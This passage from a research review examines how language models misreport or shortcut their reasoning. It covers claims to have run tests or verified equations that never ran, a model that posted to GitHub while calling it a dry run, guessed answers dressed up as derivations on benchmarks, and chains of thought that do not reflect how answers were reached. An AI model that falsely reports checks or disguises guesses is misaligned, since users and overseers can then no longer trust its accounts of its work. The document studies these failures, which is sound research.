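Cuadron and colleagues call all three patterns "overthinking", although the word more often means redundant reasoning. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each run a single score from 0 to 10 for the three combined. The score therefore does not show how often agents failed to carry out their plans, and the study gives no separate figure for agents that announce an action and end the turn.

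Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer faults, but this doesn't show that planning instead of acting caused the failures. Smaller models tended to have higher scores, and they would probably have fixed fewer faults anyway.

A comparison within one model is more convincing. OpenAI's o1 at low effort repaired 21.0% of the faults. When the researchers ran it twice on each fault and kept the run with the lower score, it repaired 27.3%. The judge did not know which repairs had worked, so the score reflected something in the runs associated with failure.

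Agents should not necessarily reason less, since o1 scored slightly better at high effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77), where lower is better. The format of the actions may matter more. When o1 at high effort could use its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing its actions as structured text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its repair rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The model may fail to carry out some plans because it is poor at expressing actions in the format the software expects. Cuadron and colleagues are cautious about this result because the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of tool use over several turns.

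### Claiming checks that never ran

Falsely saying "I ran the tests and they pass" is more misleading than saying "I will run the tests" and not doing it, because in the second case the user at least knows that the result is still to come. Suppose an agent writes a program for the stockroom and reports that it ran the program and got 369. If the log contains an edit but no run, the report is false, even though 369 is correct.

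The log can also show that a claim is only partly true. For example, an agent may have checked the program's syntax without testing its output. A test that ran before the last edit provides little evidence about the final version. To verify a claim, a reader has to find a call of the right type, made after the last relevant change, with output that supports the claim.

If a model had no way to do what it described, no log is needed to show that it didn't do it. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so.

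Halstead and Westover describe a related case in which they asked o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They note that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks that are beyond their abilities. When a model shows no reasoning, it is hard to tell whether such a claim is an unintentional fabrication, an attempt to please the user or deliberate deception. They report that a reasoning model's chain of thought frequently shows that the deception is intentional.

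At least some of these claims have a less sinister explanation. People who write "I ran this and got 369" have usually run the code, and models learn from a great deal of text by such people. A model that imitates the style of a finished report may write the same sentence without running anything. The false claim alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but if the model first notes in its chain of thought that it can't run the code, that is evidence against imitation.

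The problem has continued in newer models. According to Forkast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the family's three models, updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although Sol had not done the work. This form of the failure is particularly harmful because a later reader of the draft would have no transcript to check.

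Many of the card's observations came from "deployment simulation", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In this method, researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. This should give a better picture of ordinary use than prompts written to provoke bad behaviour.

Rates are harder to find than examples. According to OpenAI figures that TechInformed quoted when GPT-5 launched, 4.8% of o3's responses were deceptive in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. These figures cover all kinds of deception, so they don't show how many responses claimed that the model had run a check when it hadn't. OpenAI has repeated its deception tests on later models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which it describes the tests mainly as a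 way to catch regressions.

*Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a much lower figure. Automated monitoring of the company's internal use found certain dishonest behaviours in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%). In one example, the model pretended to do a dry run of an action on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but really posted there. That claim was false in a different way, because the model did more than it reported.

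The two companies' figures differ by a factor of about ten thousand, but the companies counted different behaviours, in different kinds of use, with different detectors, so the gap doesn't show that one company's models are that much more honest. An agent may also produce hundreds of completions in one session, so a rate per completion can look tiny when the rate per session is not. At two cases per million completions, a session of 500 completions would have about a 0.1% chance of containing at least one case.

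Neither figure measures the share of claimed checks that an agent actually ran, which is the number its users would most want. Researchers with access to the logs could calculate it by searching for a tool call that matches each statement such as "I tested this".

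## Guessing and presenting the guess as a solution

When a model guesses the answer to a physics problem and writes a few lines of argument around it, the reader has to know enough physics to notice that the argument doesn't lead to the answer. There is no log to check, as there is for a claim like "I ran the tests."

Ren and colleagues describe a problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. The problem tests whether the solver can derive the shape from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck on the tension in the rope and wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact". It recalled that the shape is a parabola and added a two-line justification. The model got full credit because the answer was right.

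### What makes a solution a hack

A hacked solution, in Ren and colleagues' sense, has the right answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut that doesn't establish it. They apply three tests:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem exists to test.
- The shortcut bypasses the targeted reasoning. A valid method that merely differs from the reference solution does not.
- The solution doesn't independently establish the answer, for instance because it only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions. The last-digit guess in the pens problem falls short in this way.

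They sorted the hacks they found into five strategies and a leftover category.

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Homes in on a number by trial where the problem calls for analysis | Finds six consecutive primes by testing numbers near the sixth root of their product |
| Enumeration | Goes through candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | Tries values in a quadratic equation until some of them work |
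| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | Reads a formula involving the golden ratio off the first six terms of a sequence |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | States a "known" formula for the longest tour of 1,038 points on a circle and checks it for 4, 6 and 8 points |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks that it fits | Recalls likely salts until one has the right metal content |
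| Other | Asserts the decisive result, or solves an easier problem | Drops a condition stated in the problem |

Whether a solution counts as clean or hacked depends on how the model uses a technique. In two chemistry problems, the model had to identify a metal salt, and it tested candidates both times. In the clean solution, it first derived an equation linking the unknown masses, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out the other candidates. In the hacked solution, it recalled thallium sulfate and checked only that thallium makes up 81% of the mass. The same check would also have ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), but the model never calculated their percentages.

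About two-thirds of the physics hacks were formula guesses, and 60% of the chemistry hacks were answer guesses. Search and pattern strategies made up a quarter of the mathematics hacks and were uncommon in the other subjects. These shares are rough, because an early version of the automatic judge and a human expert assigned the same strategy to less than half of the solutions that both classified as hacks.

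### Why guesses are often right

A model's guess can be well informed. Epoch AI, a research group, asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 raw chains of thought that OpenAI's o3-mini-high had written for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Thirteen of the chains ended in a correct answer. In a substantial minority of those, the mathematicians found some degree of "cheesing", the group's word for guessing the answer without all the intended reasoning. In one output, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. The problem writers had tried to make the answers impossible to guess, but this does little to prevent a model from using a good conjecture.

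Memory may also help a model guess correctly. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions in which a small model suddenly wrote the right result after confused or invalid steps. They had the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, the list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include it about 6% of the time.

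The list included the right answer for 83% of the problems with such "miracle steps", compared with 63% of those where the model reached the right answer through other faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers in training and jumped to them when a derivation failed. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model could also rank an answer highly after narrowing down the possibilities internally.

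### Counting the hacks

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The problems came from science and mathematics competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for recent models. The researchers asked the models for full step-by-step reasoning and did not mention hacking in the prompt.

Three judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, voted on whether each solution was a hack. They saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judged its own solutions, so when one of the three had written the solution, the other two had to agree.

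To calibrate the panel, experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The researchers used 180 of these to refine the judges' instructions and kept 120 for a final test.

Their main measure is derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of problems for which the model gave a correct answer that was not a hack:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that were hacks)

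GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and 21.0% of those correct answers were hacks. Its adjusted accuracy, which excludes the hacks, is therefore 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | Adjusted accuracy | Hacks among all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
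| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% | 20.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% | 60.4% |

The share of correct answers that were hacks ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across the models. The adjustment also changes the ranking, with GPT-5.5 falling from first to third and Gemini 3.1 Pro rising from fifth to second. But Gemini was on the judging panel, which gave it an advantage over models that were not. Both remaining judges had to call a panel member's solution a hack, while two votes out of three were enough for any other model's solution. The 44.1% for GPT-4.1 is based on a small sample, roughly 15 hacks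 among 34 correct answers.

A hack by definition has a correct answer, but the last column counts shortcuts in all solutions, including wrong ones. GPT-4.1 took a shortcut in most of its solutions, but only about 7% of those shortcuts led to a correct answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the table implies that solutions with a shortcut were correct about 43% of the time and clean ones about 42% of the time, so a reader could not have told from the correctness of its answers which solutions took a shortcut.

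### Harder problems and newer versions

Ren and colleagues define the hack ratio as the share of all solutions that contain a shortcut. It was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE. Weaker models account for some of this rise. For the strongest current version from each model family, the ratios were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

The hack ratio doesn't depend only on difficulty. It was 16% on PHYBench, one of the hardest physics sets, and 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. PHYBench asks for formulas, which are harder to find by trial than whole numbers. Ren and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive and don't claim that answer format causes hacking.

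They also compared successive versions of three model families on the same problems, using one outside judge per family:

- GPT: 49.5% for GPT-5.1, 39.1% for GPT-5.2 and 37.0% for GPT-5.4.
- Gemini Pro: 20.7% for version 2.5, 14.9% for version 3 and 13.4% for version 3.1.
- Claude Opus: 50.3% for version 4.5, 43.2% for 4.6, 20.4% for 4.7 and 35.2% for 4.8.

The judges differ in strictness, so these figures show trends within a family but can't be used to rank the families. The only reversal is Opus 4.8, which took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7 and was less accurate. Every judge the researchers tried found this increase in shortcuts. The researchers don't identify a cause. They conjecture that training which rewards only correct final answers encourages hacking in general, but ran no training experiment to test this.

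### Telling models not to guess

If a model hacks a problem that it could have solved properly, forbidding the hack should produce a proper solution. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three panel models with four anti-shortcut prompts, all of which let the model reply "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY". In the "guardrail" prompt, they told the model that only reasoning that forces the answer would earn credit, but allowed exhaustive search where no analytic method exists. The strictest prompt, "pre-commit", required the model to name its method before starting and then mark each key step as derived or guessed.

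| Prompt | Hack ratio | Accuracy | Declined to answer | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.3% | 41.5% | 0% | 34.7% |
| Guardrail | 12.6% | 39.8% | 13.1% | 35.1% |
| Pre-commit | 6.9% | 33.3% | 22.5% | 31.3% |

With the pre-commit prompt, the hack ratio and accuracy both fell, and adjusted accuracy fell less. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not have derived the hacked answers, because when the shortcuts were blocked, the models refused instead of deriving more answers.

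This is reasonable as an average, but "pre-commit" also removed some good answers. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 were hacks and 3.4 were answers that the panel had accepted as clean. Most of the loss of clean answers was in Claude Opus 4.7, whose adjusted accuracy dropped from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's hardly changed. The competition mathematics problems were easier, and some hacks there did turn into derivations. Adjusted accuracy on them rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under another prompt, which required the model to prove that its answer was the only possible one.

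The experiment also can't rule out better-disguised guesses. The researchers used the same expert labels to write the prompts and to tune the judges, so the prompts describe what the judges look for. If a model responded by writing a more convincing derivation around the same guess, its measured hack ratio would fall and its adjusted accuracy would rise.

The refusals are useful to a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Wrong answers fell from 58.5% of the total under the standard prompt to 44.2% under "pre-commit", and such a user might accept the loss of some correct answers in return.

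### Is a search really a shortcut?

Numerical search takes real work, and in the six-primes problem it also settled the answer, since no other primes have the same product. That solution looks sound by the third test. It counts as a hack only if the problem was meant to test something else. The case study mentions an "intended number-theoretic derivation" but doesn't describe it.

Ren and colleagues point out that a solver can find a root by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on it, without making an error or doing any of the analysis that the problem was written to test. This is a fair point about a benchmark that is supposed to measure analysis, since a high score achieved by searching would be misleading, but it is less relevant to someone who just needs the six primes.

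They also limit where the label applies. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of solutions to a set of recall questions, although recalling the answer was the intended method. They therefore recommend adjusted accuracy only for benchmarks that test derivations, and advise checking mixed benchmarks such as HLE subject by subject.

The third test is the most useful part of the definition outside benchmarks because a reader can apply it without knowing what the problem's author had in mind. The thallium answer counts as a guess under this test, while the six primes count as a solution.

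### How far to trust the labels

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. A judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on about 65%, because the experts found hacks in 35.2% of them. The panel did far better than this baseline in mathematics (79.6% against 54%) but slightly worse in chemistry (64.9% against 67%), so the chemistry figures deserve little weight.

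The panel found 61.2% of the hacks that experts had confirmed. The most revealing hacks it missed read like derivations. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and a judge accepted the claim. The expert factored the number as 23² × 1867.

Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the disagreement may reflect borderline cases rather than mistakes by the panel. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, and estimate that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective.

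They call all their hack ratios lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. But they had deliberately included extra suspected hacks in the labelled sample. When hacks are rarer, the panel has fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake. At the same error rates, it would overcount hacks whenever the true hack ratio was below about 30%, and most of the stronger models have measured ratios below that.

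The appendix corrects for this using the earlier single judge. In physics, experts confirmed 53.6% of the solutions that judge had flagged as hacks and found hacks in 16.7% of those it had passed. The judge flagged about 13% of the physics solutions in the full collection, so the corrected figure is 0.536 × 13% + 0.167 × 87%, or about 22%. The corrected figures for mathematics and chemistry are also higher than the originals. Undercounting is therefore likely for the three models in the experts' sample, taken together. These figures don't establish a lower bound for each of the eleven models, or for the share of correct answers that were hacks.

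### Illogical shortcuts in Putnam problems

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, use a narrower definition that doesn't depend on what a problem is meant to test. In an "unfaithful illogical shortcut", a model uses clearly invalid reasoning to reach its answer and never acknowledges this in the solution.

One example is a problem from the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The answer is only n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

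The missing proof is short. For n = 2, a, b and c would all have to be divisible by 3, and for larger n they would all have to be even. In both cases, dividing out the common factor gives a smaller solution with the same property, and positive integers can't shrink forever. The model instead refers to a careful examination, which resembles an agent's false claim to have run a test.

The researchers started with 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct final answers. Judge models split each solution into steps and identified the ones the answer depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the model later corrected it. One of the researchers reviewed every solution that met all the criteria.

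| Model | Thinking | Correct solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 18.84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 4.39% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 3.70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 1.16% |
| Qwen 72B IT | No | 8.70% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 2.44% |

Reasoning models had lower rates in all three pairs, but the counts are small. The 18.84% is 13 solutions out of 69, and the 1.16% is two out of 172.

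The two Qwen rates seem to have been calculated with swapped totals. They correspond to 10 out of 115 for Qwen 72B and 1 out of 41 for QwQ, but according to the same paper, QwQ solved 115 problems and Qwen 72B solved 41. With the totals swapped back, the rates would be about 24% for Qwen 72B and 0.9% for QwQ, a much larger gap.

A repeat of the evaluation with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also found fewer shortcuts in the reasoning models than in the others. But the newer judge flagged many more solutions overall, including 34.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and 9.9% for R1. These rates appear to count the judge's own flags, without the manual review behind the original rates. The evidence for a gap between reasoning and other models is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

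Arcuschin and colleagues also tested other explanations. Memorised answers can't easily account for the 2024 example, because the competition took place after the model's training data ended. The researchers also showed each model its own solutions in a new conversation to see whether it could recognise its errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking flagged 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcut steps and 88 of its roughly 1,240 other steps. It could usually recognise the bad step afterwards, but this doesn't show that it represented the step as invalid while writing it.

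Finally, the same model attempted the 13 affected problems twice more. It took a shortcut in 17 of the 26 new attempts, and only 5 of those 17 ended in the correct answer. The main study excluded wrong answers, so its rates don't cover most shortcuts of this kind.

### Arguing for both answers

The same paper includes a larger experiment on arguments that models seem to construct after choosing an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first, so exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

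When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it often incorrectly answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times.

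The researchers examined 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to say yes or no to that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the paper reported 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions, for which the same answer to both versions might be defensible.

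The cause is not settled. The models may lean towards an answer and then find reasons for it, or the wording of a question may change which facts they recall. Different recall can't explain the cases where a model changed its argument but used the same facts, which were a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithful pairs rose from two to nine when its thinking budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It had often declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget, but with the large one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no.

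### What newer models do

The newest models in these two experiments date from early to mid-2025, and later models are much stronger. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on AIME and on HMMT, another competition scored by final answers. It also reports that top models do well in contests that require proofs. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

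The problem persists on harder questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from HLE. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were correct with no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step. About 16% of the correct answers (24 of 154) came with faulty reasoning.

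These 24 aren't necessarily hacks. Yeadon and colleagues looked for false statements and did not count an omitted proof or an unsupported but plausible claim as an error, so the elastic rope solution would pass if its two-line justification contained nothing false. A solution with two sign errors that cancel out would fail, even if it involved no guessing.

Even specialists had difficulty locating the errors. The human review and a separate review by AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error for 79.3% of the solutions they both covered. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 mixed cases.

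The researchers also examined 99 HLE physics questions closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept. Where a faulty answer is left uncorrected, a model would lose the point for deriving the true answer and gain it for guessing the faulty one.

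## How models learn to skip steps from their training data

Models learn some of their skipping from human writing. People often leave steps out when they write solutions, and a model trained to predict their text learns to do the same. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed form of the thinking behind it, with the reasoning steps usually missing. If an answer key gives only 369 for the pens problem, a model that trains on it sees the question and the answer but not the intermediate result, 408.

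### Thought leaps

*Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this kind of omission a "thought leap". One of its examples is the problem of how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. A solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16 and then goes straight to 15 + 1 = 16 throws. It leaves out the step showing that there are 15 different totals, and a reader who calculates 16 − 2 = 14 will wonder where the 15 came from.

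In the formal definition, a solution is a sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the question. A function V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is true if the move from sₖ to sₖ₊₁ is logically sound and detailed enough. A thought leap lies between any two neighbouring steps for which V is false. The definition gives no rule for calculating V, and how much detail is enough depends on the reader. The researchers avoided this problem by deleting steps from existing solutions, so they knew where the gaps were.

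To measure the harm from missing steps, researchers deleted one, two, three or all of the intermediate steps from each solution in MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 math problems with worked solutions. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each version for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K.

| Training solutions | Accuracy at the end | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.6% | 70.5% |
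| One step deleted | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| Two steps deleted | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Three steps deleted | 39.8% | 48.4% |
| All intermediate steps deleted | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The last row is the most striking, because the same model got 54% with no fine-tuning when its prompt contained four worked examples. Training on solutions without steps apparently taught it to answer at once, and it then failed on problems it could already solve. The other rows probably overstate the harm from gaps in human-written solutions, because the researchers deleted steps at random, whereas a human author tends to leave out the steps that seem obvious.

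### Finding and filling the gaps

The researchers then trained a model, CoT-Bridge, to find each place where a solution is missing a step and write the step. For training data, they took complete solutions of at least six steps, deleted up to three steps from most of them and left about a fifth intact, so that the model would also learn to recognize when nothing was missing.

In a test of CoT-Bridge on 10,000 further solutions, the researchers reported 78% for both precision (the share of flagged places that were real gaps) and recall (the share of real gaps that it flagged). These figures probably understate its performance. The researchers also tried inserting a step at every possible position, and recall was only 79.6% even though this method must hit every gap. The most likely reason is that solutions with no gap, about a fifth of the test, scored zero. Excluding those solutions, CoT-Bridge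 found about 98% of the gaps. But the researchers had made these gaps in the same way as the ones in its training data, and natural omissions may be harder to spot.

They next used CoT-Bridge to repair two published training sets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, and trained two models on the original and repaired versions. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B on NuminaMath, where the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.9% to 49.7%. The other three combinations of model and training set gained between 1.4 and 3.4 points. Without AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems but counts for a sixth of the average, the largest gain would be 3.9 points.

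Adding steps to the training data helped more when they filled detected gaps. For a small Qwen model trained on NuminaMath, steps inserted at random positions raised the average score by 0.6 points, while steps inserted at detected gaps raised it by 3.4. With MetaMathQA, the gains were 1.8 and 3.4 points, so about half of the 3.4-point gain there may have come from having more steps, regardless of where they went.

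Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. When the researchers removed only the inserted steps at the ends of solutions, about 2% of all inserted steps, the Qwen model's average on NuminaMath fell by 3.0 points. Removing the inserted steps in the middle, 56% of the total, lowered it by 3.4 points. Either the closing steps are remarkably valuable, or scores vary by a couple of points from one training run to the next.

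The advantage carried over into reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the Qwen model trained on repaired solutions started 5.2 points ahead of the one trained on the originals (67.4% against 62.2%) and was still 4.2 points ahead after 270 updates. All the models in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and CoT-Bridge was trained only on mathematics.

### Gaps in long chains of thought

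Reasoning models often write repetitive chains of thought, while short worked solutions contain few unnecessary steps. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that models predicted the final answer better when researchers replaced the middle of a long chain in the training data, and worse when they replaced the beginning or the end. It suggests that models may fill in missing parts more effectively than they learn from redundant ones.

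However, some steps in a long chain can't be removed without making the trained model less accurate. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) deleted 33%, 67% or all of the reasoning steps from 4,618 correct chains before training models on them. Accuracy fell steadily as more steps were deleted, down to the base model's level. The trained models also wrote shorter responses, which could account for some of the loss. But length can't explain all of it, because inserting steps from unrelated problems made the responses longer and accuracy still fell to the base model's level or below.

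Developers can also accidentally train a reasoning model to stop writing a chain of thought by fine-tuning it on ordinary questions and answers that don't contain one. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that the damage depended on how the examples represented the missing reasoning. Qwen3-8B kept its reasoning better when the examples had no thinking tags, while Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B kept theirs better when each example had an empty thinking block. The effect also spread to subjects outside the fine-tuning data. Accuracy stayed high among the responses that still contained valid reasoning, so fine-tuning seems to have reduced how often the models reasoned more than how well they could reason.

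### Writing a step and ignoring it

A model can also learn to write a step and not use it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this happens by training small transformers from scratch on a single type of sum:

a × b − c → d − c → o

The first part is the prompt, the second is the one reasoning step, with d standing for a × b, and o is the answer. (Some examples have a plus sign instead of the minus.) All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around, like hours on a clock. One example is

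2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

because 18 − 19 = −1, which wraps around to 96.

The model can now reach the answer by calculating 18 − 19 from the step it has just written, or by going back to the prompt and working out 2 × 9 − 19 internally. Both methods give the same output, so the researchers change the written step to tell them apart. If they replace 18 with 30, a model that uses the step answers 30 − 19 = 11, while a model that uses the prompt still answers 96.

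They call the first "stepwise" reasoning and the second "skip-step" reasoning. In perfect stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step, while in perfect skip-step reasoning it depends only on the prompt. "Skip-step" here therefore does not refer to an unexecuted plan or a bare answer, because no step is missing from the text.

Their main measure is the non-flip rate. For each of n test prompts, the model writes its step, and the researchers record the answer it considers most probable. They then replace d with a random number and record the most probable answer again:

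non-flip rate = (number of prompts with the same answer both times) / n

In the example, a change from 96 to 11 counts as 0, and staying at 96 counts as 1. A perfect skip-step model scores 100%, while a perfect stepwise model scores about 1%, because one in 97 random replacements matches the original number.

A second measure, which doesn't need an intervention, counts how many outputs with a wrong step still end in the right answer. If the model writes 30 − 19 and then 96, it can't have got the 96 from that step.

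### How wrong steps teach a model to skip

The researchers added two kinds of noise to the training data. Prompt noise replaces one of the two numbers being multiplied with a random number, as in 5 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. Reasoning noise replaces their product in the intermediate step, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 30 − 19 → 96. In both cases the final answer is still correct for the original problem.

Training rewards better prediction, so it favours ignoring a written reasoning step when the step is noisier than the prompt. With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, a model that calculates from the prompt will match the training answer about 99% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model that calculates from the written step.

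At each level of prompt noise, both measures of skipping stayed close to zero until reasoning noise reached a critical threshold, then rose sharply. The threshold was higher than the level of prompt noise, so the models kept using the written step even when the prompt was slightly more reliable.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Calculating d − c takes one operation, while a × b − c takes two. The best evidence comes from noiseless data, where the model learned to use the written step even though both rules predict every answer perfectly.

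They tested this explanation in two ways. When they made the prompt harder by using three operations instead of two, the models tolerated more reasoning noise before they began to skip. When they put d − c before a × b − c, the model still relied on d − c, so it wasn't just using whichever expression came last. It therefore takes more noise to make models skip steps that save a lot of work, which may be one reason to write solutions with substantial steps.

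In real training data, too, the final answers could be more reliable than the steps, which is the condition that produced skipping here. If developers collect solutions written by a model and keep those with the right final answer, some will still contain a wrong step, as about 16% of the correct physics answers did in the test by Yeadon and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

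### Phases of training

With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, the model went through four phases:

- It learned the format, putting the operators and arrows in the right places. This took about 1,000 updates.
- It used the written step, and its accuracy reached about 90%.
- It compared the two sources. If they agreed, it gave the answer, and if they disagreed, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Accuracy stayed flat.
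- It switched to the prompt, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

With the last change, the model got better at the task, but its written step no longer affected the answer. Anyone tracking only accuracy would see just the improvement. Wang and colleagues warn that long training on worked solutions may make written reasoning less faithful in this way.

They describe the third phase as implicit self-verification, because the model's internal activity distinguished chains with a consistent step from chains with an inconsistent one. The model never wrote that anything was wrong, so the check was visible only in its uncertainty. When both kinds of noise were at 10%, the model remained in this phase until training ended. If the prompt and the step disagree at that noise level, each has about a 47% chance of being the correct one, so the best prediction would divide nearly all the probability between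 two answers. The model instead spread it over 97, leaving most of the available information unused. The researchers suspect that training had got stuck.

When reasoning noise was lower than prompt noise (1% against 10%), the model ended up using the reasoning step. Even at the same noise levels, the random seed affected when the model moved between phases and sometimes which phase it ended in.

### Shortcuts

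Some problems can be answered without the intermediate step. To study these, Wang and colleagues changed the sum to (a − b) × c → d × c → o, modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. If c is 19, the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when d is odd. They also count c = 2 as a shortcut, although it only guarantees an even answer.

They report more skipping on these problems than on the full test set, and conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful. (One sentence in the paper gives the non-flip rate as lower on shortcut problems, but the figure and the appendix support the opposite.)

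A model that always uses the written step would also appear to skip on these problems, which weakens the comparison. Replacing d can't change the answer if c is 0, and half of all replacements leave it the same if c is 19. If the three values of c are equally common, a model that followed every step correctly would have a non-flip rate of about 52% on the shortcut problems and 8% on the full set. The second measure has the same flaw, since a wrong d multiplied by 0 still gives the right answer. Shortcuts may well encourage skipping, but a fair test would have to subtract these baselines.

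The main experiments used three-layer transformers and chains with one reasoning step. A five-layer model also learned to skip steps, and did so faster. The same phases appeared with a larger modulus, which made the task harder. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to one tiny model, but these models are still very different from a commercial model that writes thousands of words and has gone through reinforcement learning.

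### Skipping that goes away with more training

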